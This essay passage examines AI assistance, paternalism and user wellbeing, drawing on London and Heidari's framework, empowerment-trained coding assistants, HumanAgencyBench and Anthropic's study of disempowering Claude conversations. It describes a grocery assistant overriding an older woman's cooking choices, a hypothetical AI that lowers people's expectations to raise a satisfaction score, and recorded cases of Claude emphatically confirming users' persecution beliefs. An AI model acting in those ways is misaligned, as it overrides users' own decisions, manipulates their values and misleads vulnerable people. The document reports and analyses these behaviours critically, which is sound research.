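Paternalism and exploitation are kinds of domination, and coercion and deception are common ways to achieve them. In London and Heidari's main example, a worried relative acts paternalistically by buying a monitoring system for an older adult who values privacy more than safety. Threatening to stop helping around the house unless the system stays on would also be coercion, and hiding how much it records would be deception. An insurance company that arranged the same monitoring to save itself money would be exploiting the older adult.

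The wrongs are most serious when they affect a person's basic capabilities or best lives. Tricking somebody into sitting at a different table is still deception, but it may violate neither condition.

### Healthier against her will

One of London and Heidari's examples of assistance is an AI that plans meals and orders groceries for an older adult. Suppose an eighty-year-old woman with such an assistant loves to cook rich food for her friends. She knows the food is bad for her heart and thinks it's worth the risk. The assistant starts ordering substitutes for butter and salt, and she can't override it, but her health improves.

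Say that she has two aims, cooking and health, and scores each possible life from 0 to 10.

| | Cooking | Health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The life she chose | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| A healthier life she could have chosen | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| The life the assistant imposes | 6 | 9 | 15 |

An AI that maximised the total would count this as a benefit. A hedonist might agree if the woman had enough extra years to enjoy, but a desire theorist would probably object. London and Heidari's first condition doesn't decide the case, because if the minimum for health were 4, she would be above it with or without the substitutes. But the assistant violates the second condition, because no life now open to her is as good for cooking as the one she chose.

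If the assistant had only suggested the new recipes, she would have kept her old options and gained one better than 6 and 8. The suggestion would count as assistance under London and Heidari's formula, even if she ignored it.

They do allow some paternalism. In their example, a man who is deep in conversation steps onto the wrong train, and his friend pulls him off. Such an act is justified if four things are true:

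1. The friend knows what the man would choose if he were well informed and thinking clearly.
2. The man is missing some fact that would change his choice.
3. There is no way to tell him in time.
4. The interference does him less harm than the mistake would.

The grocery assistant fails this test, because the woman knows the risks and has made up her mind. Even if her doctor had just prescribed a drug that made salt dangerous, the assistant could message her. An AI that can talk to its user at any time will rarely meet the third requirement, except in emergencies such as automatic braking. London and Heidari also warn that people who act paternalistically are often too confident about what others value.

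People can also restrict themselves in advance, for example by installing software that stops them from sending messages when drunk or that blocks phone calls from fraudsters. London and Heidari's account supports such a restriction if it expressed the person's considered values and their later wish to override it is only a passing desire. But their model assumes that considered values stay the same, so it gives no guidance if someone has changed their mind, as Alice may have done when she asked for a burger after all.

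### Satisfaction without improvement

A wellbeing target has clear advantages over the weaker targets. It gives no credit for an idle assistant or a panel of meaningless buttons, and under most theories it counts a harmful addiction as a loss. If it includes a minimum standard for basic capabilities, it also gives an AI a reason to offer schooling to the woman who asked only for a stove. These advantages disappear if the AI raises scores on a measure without improving people's wellbeing or capabilities.

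Suppose an AI maximises a person's satisfaction, which equals how well their life is going minus what they expect from life. Someone whose life is a 5 and who expects a 7 has a satisfaction of −2. Finding them a better job would raise their life to 6 and their satisfaction to −1. Convincing them that nobody can expect more than a 4 would raise their satisfaction to 1. The AI would therefore produce more satisfaction by creating an adaptive preference than by improving the person's life.

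*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how similar substitutions happen in organisations. A user's desire for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for a platform, then advertising views for its customers, then quarterly revenue for investors. Schools that set out to educate people end up working to raise test scores instead. In a long conversation with an AI, users may accept suggestions they would never have thought of themselves, and their satisfaction afterwards could reflect either good help or subtle manipulation.

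London and Heidari's definition of deception would rule out the AI that lowers people's expectations with lies, which is a reason to combine a wellbeing target with conditions on how the AI may act. They say they don't currently intend their model for automatic checking by computer, because they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties. Like Turner's inequality, it is meant to help people think clearly about a system. This avoids the worst problems of optimising a score, but gives designers nothing they could train an AI to satisfy.

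### Who writes the list?

Critics call objective list theories élitist because these theories imply that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Alison Jaggar has criticised Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power, and Bernard Williams questioned what makes something a capability at all. Heitzig and Potham add that a list of basic capabilities is hard to compile, and that an AI would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it.

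Defenders have several replies. Under hybrid theories, friendship or knowledge benefits people only if they also enjoy or want it. This protects the woman who cooks with butter, but it weakens the case for offering school to someone who has learned not to want it. A list can also include autonomy, in which case forcing one good on somebody deprives them of another. Crisp also points out that a theory of what is good for people doesn't by itself permit anyone to interfere. One could think a neighbour is wasting her life and still believe that nobody may stop her.

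Capability theorists can add that they want people to have opportunities, and that they usually let people decide whether to use them. London and Heidari base their minimum on an interest they think everyone shares in being able to form, pursue and revise a plan for their own life. This is a strong argument for health, safety and practical reason, because almost any plan requires them. It is a weaker argument for the whole of Nussbaum's list, which includes living in relation to other species, because a person can form and revise a plan without having much to do with them.

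### Values instead of preferences

Edelman and colleagues think designers can avoid imposing a list if they learn about people's values instead of their preferences. A preference only shows that someone ranks one thing above another. If a man puts his career before his family, the ranking looks the same whether he is ambitious or afraid of what his colleagues think. Economists have tried to correct for this, for example by leaving out choices driven by addiction. But to decide which choices to leave out, they need a view about what is good for people, and they can't get that view from the preferences themselves.

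Written principles have a different weakness, which is that they can be too vague to guide action. An AI instructed to "be helpful" might respond to a student's take-home exam by giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas, and the instruction doesn't specify which of these is helpful. Edelman and colleagues therefore want "thick models of value", which also represent why something matters to a person and how it relates to other things they care about. These models don't prescribe which values people should have, but they restrict what can count as a value. With such a model, an assistant whose user wants to live healthily might learn that she cares about vitality and joy in moving around, and stop trying to optimise her blood test results.

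The most developed example they give is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response and treats the answers as their values, leaving out slogans and anything that is only a means to another end. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and a program combines these judgements to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

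This result is encouraging for a method of settling disagreements, but people can find a process fair even if it doesn't make anyone's life better. Some participants began their interviews by saying that the girl should not have an abortion because of what the Bible says, and ended up valuing chances for her to talk to trusted mentors. Edelman and colleagues regard this as uncovering the value behind a slogan. A believer might answer that obeying scripture was the value, and that the interviewer had talked people out of it.

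Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples. Potham and Heitzig, who is one of Edelman's co-authors, argue that learning values seems to require an even deeper understanding of the world than learning goals does. The proposal also leaves open how to tell whether an AI that helps people reflect on their values is giving real moral help or subtly manipulating them.

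## Agency and wellbeing in language-model assistants

Most of the calculations so far require a list of states the world could be in and a list of goals a person might have. A program can make both lists for a small grid, but nobody can make them for a woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, because the consequences could affect most of the rest of her life and the chatbot has only what she types to go on.

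A person's real prospects are hard to measure, so researchers who work with language models use easier measures, such as how predictable the person's next words are, how a model replies to a test message, or what users report about their lives. Any of these can improve while the person's prospects stay the same or get worse.

### Leaving decisions to the programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies effective empowerment, the information that a person's actions carry about what follows, to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. The state is the text of the program so far. The assistant proposes a continuation, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and then keeps typing.

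Predictable text carries little information, so it makes little difference who types it. The paper expresses this as an upper limit:

I(next token; future text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far)

A token is a word or part of a word. The left-hand side is the programmer's effective empowerment over the next token, and the right-hand side is an observer's uncertainty about that token. If the observer is almost sure what comes next, the left-hand side must be close to zero. Calculating the uncertainty exactly would take a complete model of the programmer, so a language model estimates it instead. Training then has four steps:

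1. Take a program that somebody has written and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate how probable the text after the cut was, token by token.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold that the designers choose.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that stretch and then stop.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.5. The combined probability is 0.87 for the first three and 0.43 for all four. If η is 0.32, the combined probability must stay above about 0.8, so the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. Nobody has to say which suggestions were helpful or what the program was for.

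The inequality shows that a predictable token has little influence, but an unpredictable one may have little influence too. A programmer might call a variable "total" or "result", and the assistant would leave that choice to them even though the program runs the same either way. Calculating influence exactly wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the later text repeats the name and so depends on the choice, just as the lamp patterns depended on the meaningless buttons. The opposite error, making an important choice for the programmer, is more serious. If most programmers store passwords insecurely, the insecure line is predictable, and the assistant learns to write it for them.

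In the main experiments, one language model played the programmer and another the assistant. They worked on 554 competition problems, and the simulated programmer could type up to ten tokens in each of 50 rounds. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test and, for comparison, the best result from any assistant without empowerment training.

| Assistant | Simulated programmer | With empowerment training | Best alternative |
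|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The trained assistant came first every time, although its lead with Qwen3 8B and the Llama programmer could be due to chance. The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 192% over assistants trained on ordinary completions, but its detailed results support a smaller figure, between 88% and 117% depending on the comparison.

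None of these comparisons includes the simulated programmer working alone. An assistant that suggests less could therefore look better because it interferes less with a programmer who is good at the task. The paper describes this problem and adds a second score, which multiplies each correct solution by 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written). A correct program that took 400 tokens of reading and 200 of writing would score 0.87. The trained assistant also had the highest second score, but Turner's test for benefit would still need the result with the assistant off.

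Eighteen real programmers then compared the trained assistant with an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. They spent 25 minutes on a problem alone and 15 minutes with each assistant, without knowing which was which. Most (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. The programmers accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained one's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained assistant.

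The trained assistant also made far fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333. Given the acceptance rates, people accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other, so they preferred the assistant that contributed less. This is good evidence that they found it less annoying. The study does not report whether they solved more problems with it, which benefit would require.

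For the real users, η was 4 instead of 0.32. The stretches of text used for training then needed a total probability of only about 6%, so they could run through three 50/50 choices in a row before stopping. The theory explains why an assistant should stop at uncertain points, but this threshold was chosen because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it.

### Grading replies for agency

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future through their actions. They test 25 language models on six behaviours they think support agency, using 500 simulated messages per behaviour.

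| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out something essential | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
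| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

One language model wrote and filtered the messages, and another graded the replies. Each reply starts with 10 points and loses some for every fault. In one test, a statistics student wants to understand a puzzling result without having it explained directly. A reply loses 7 points for giving the full answer and 4 for failing to ask guiding questions. One reply that suggested an experiment and asked questions scored 10, while another that explained the answer straight away scored 0.

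The models' results varied so much between behaviours that a single ranking would be misleading. Anthropic's Claude models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. On deferring important decisions, Anthropic's models scored 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%. Newer models were much better at asking clarifying questions, but Claude's scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90% in version 3.5 to between 12% and 24% in version 4. Agency support therefore does not reliably improve as models become more capable.

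To check the grading, Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, the grading model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, compared with 0.32 for an individual person's agreement with the average of the others. The grading model was therefore a reasonable stand-in for the group, but people disagreed considerably about which replies had the faults.

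Some of that disagreement may be about what agency requires. Suppose an exhausted woman asks a model to choose between two jobs for her. In an assistance game, her request is evidence that she wants somebody else to decide, but a model that does as she asks loses points on the benchmark. So does a model that agrees to be a companion to a lonely man who understands what he is getting. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some people would want the model to agree, and warn developers against simply maximising the scores.

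The benchmark paper connects the learning tests with empowerment and with Turner's idea of power, since someone who learns more can usually do more later. But the benchmark grades one reply to one message, and no student acts on that reply. After receiving the same 10-point reply, one student might work through its guiding questions and be able to solve similar problems for years, while another might give up and copy the answer from somewhere else.

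### Conversations that mislead people

Records of real conversations give more direct evidence of what happens to users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and Claude models sorted and rated the conversations, so this is largely a developer's study of its own product.

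They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that

- the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- their value judgements are not authentically their own, or
- their actions do not fit their values.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might disempower them by convincing them that the land is only scrub, pressuring them into caring less about wildlife, or drafting a public comment that doesn't express their view. A person's values are rarely clear from transcripts, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. It also counts signs of actual harm, such as regret or action based on a false belief. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* gives the rates of severe potential for each of the three kinds of disempowerment.

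| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes conversations with only moderate potential, so its rate for actions can be higher than the rate of severe potential.

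These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates also vary widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall rate would rise if people used the chatbot less for code and more for advice, even if its behaviour stayed the same.

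In some of the worst cases, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Usually the user proposed something, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the agreement. Claude rarely invented the story itself. In other cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, because the words didn't feel like their own.

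Sharma and colleagues probably undercount actual harm, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot, and someone who still believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to express regret. But their study has no comparison without AI. Although it can show that a conversation reinforced a belief, it can't show how the person would have fared otherwise. A man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him might have become just as certain by reading internet forums.

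Sharma and colleagues' definition of situational disempowerment also differs from a lack of empowerment in the technical sense. A prisoner who understands her situation and acts on her values is not situationally disempowered, even though her actions can affect very little. The patient with the secretly swapped wires is situationally disempowered, despite having full empowerment in the technical sense. The study therefore checks whether people understand their choices well enough to get what they want, which channel capacity doesn't measure. It doesn't measure how many worthwhile choices they have.

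Outside researchers have started to get access to similar data. Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each analyse about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The teams chose their own questions but still used Anthropic's data and analysis tool.

### Wellbeing scores and people's lives

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) tests models against seven parts of a good life: moral character, close relationships, happiness, a sense of purpose, physical and mental health, financial security, and religious or spiritual faith. It treats a score of 90 out of 100 as strong alignment with human flourishing. This approach is close to an objective list theory of wellbeing, and it raises the same question of who writes the list, since many people would leave out faith. Even if everybody accepted the list, the score measures a model's replies, so a 90 would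 not show that users had become healthier or made more friends.

Trials can measure changes in people directly. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and MIT that used standard questionnaires to measure loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. One preregistered question was whether an engaging voice would affect users differently from a neutral voice or text. Another was whether personal conversations would affect them differently from other uses. Both questions are useful for designing a chatbot, but they compare one kind of chatbot use with another, so the answers could not show whether people would be less lonely without a chatbot.

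*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) adds that the effects of chatbot use can depend on a person's character and their reasons for using a chatbot, which existing benchmarks do not capture. The same sympathetic reply might help one person prepare to call a friend but serve as a substitute for friends for someone else.

Two other randomised trials from 2025, one led by Kirk and the other by Luettgau, tested whether sustained conversation with AI improves people's lives. According to Sharma and colleagues, neither found a discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing. The chatbots may still have had an effect, because a trial can miss a small one, or gains for some people can cancel out losses for others. But this is the result one would expect from the idle assistant, and people who claim that today's chatbots make their users happier need better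 evidence than these trials provide.

The largest recent survey again comes from a developer. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that users' wellbeing was linked to how they approached AI, but hardly at all to how much time they spent with Claude. The company surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September (News, *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds*, 2026). Users who felt in control of their use tended to report better relationships and more satisfaction with life, while those who felt resigned to AI tended to report less.

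Anthropic acknowledges that its study can't establish whether feeling in control of AI use improves wellbeing or the reverse. Someone whose life is going well may find it easier to feel in control of everything, including a chatbot, so the results don't show that people should use AI more deliberately. Diario TI's *Anthropic* lists other limits. The study had no comparison group, the company wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, and people who had cut back on Claude were more likely to drop out. If some of them had cut back because Claude was bad for them, the second survey would have missed many of the people it was most important to include.

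Of the four measures, only confidence in one's own capabilities changed significantly. It fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 points among people aged 18 to 24. Changes in Claude use did not explain the decline. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* notes that many young people start a course or a job in September, which may have contributed.

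The same article reports that people who thought they had lost a skill since they began using AI did not rate their capabilities any lower. The researchers suspect that many now count what they can do with AI's help as part of what they can do. Skill loss creates a problem for any measure that compares life with and without an assistant. Suppose a woman has a 0.6 probability of finishing a task alone and a 0.9 probability with an assistant, so the assistant's impact is 0.3. If she gets out of practice and her probability alone falls to 0.4, the measured impact rises to 0.5, although she can do no more than before and now depends on the assistant. Measuring her unaided ability before she starts using the assistant would avoid this mistake.

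### What approval tracks

Developers have far more data on whether users liked a conversation than on what happened afterwards. They often train a preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. These scores would be a convenient substitute for the formal targets if people preferred the replies that left them with more control or better lives.

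Sharma and colleagues studied conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This doesn't prove that the risky behaviour caused the approval, because these users had chosen to give feedback and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. But if they had noticed the behaviour and disliked it, the ratings should have been lower.

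Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each and selected the one that the preference model scored highest. If the model had given higher scores to replies that preserved users' agency, selecting from more replies should have made disempowering ones much rarer, but their rate barely changed. Selecting replies with this model therefore did less damage than selecting them by raw approval might have done, but it didn't protect users from disempowerment.

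Mood during a conversation is no better a measure of wellbeing. In 2025, Anthropic analysed 131,484 conversations in which people sought emotional support or advice. eWeek's *Emotional AI?* reports that users' language became more positive as they talked, but that Anthropic cautioned against reading this as a lasting change. Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of these conversations, and people may feel better after talking to someone who agrees with them, whether or not they are right.

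In the programmers' study, by contrast, participants preferred the assistant that left more of the work to them. One explanation is that a programmer soon notices a bad suggestion and has to delete it, so approval reflects the trouble it caused, whereas someone who asks whether her partner is manipulative may not learn for months whether the answer was right. Sharma and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got fewer thumbs-up than average, while those in which users had adopted false beliefs got more. The support is modest, however, because regret was one of the signs used to identify the first group.

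In the running example, approval could badly mislead a developer. The person who wants C can't see their own chance of getting it. If the general helper praises their plan and the single-goal assistant points out its flaws, they might well rate the general helper higher, even though their chance of reaching C would be 0.2 with the general helper and 0.95 with the single-goal assistant.

Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction. Asking users again after a month would probably catch many of the messages they wished they had never sent. It would work less well for false beliefs, because most of the users who had acted on a distorted view of reality still believed it, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.
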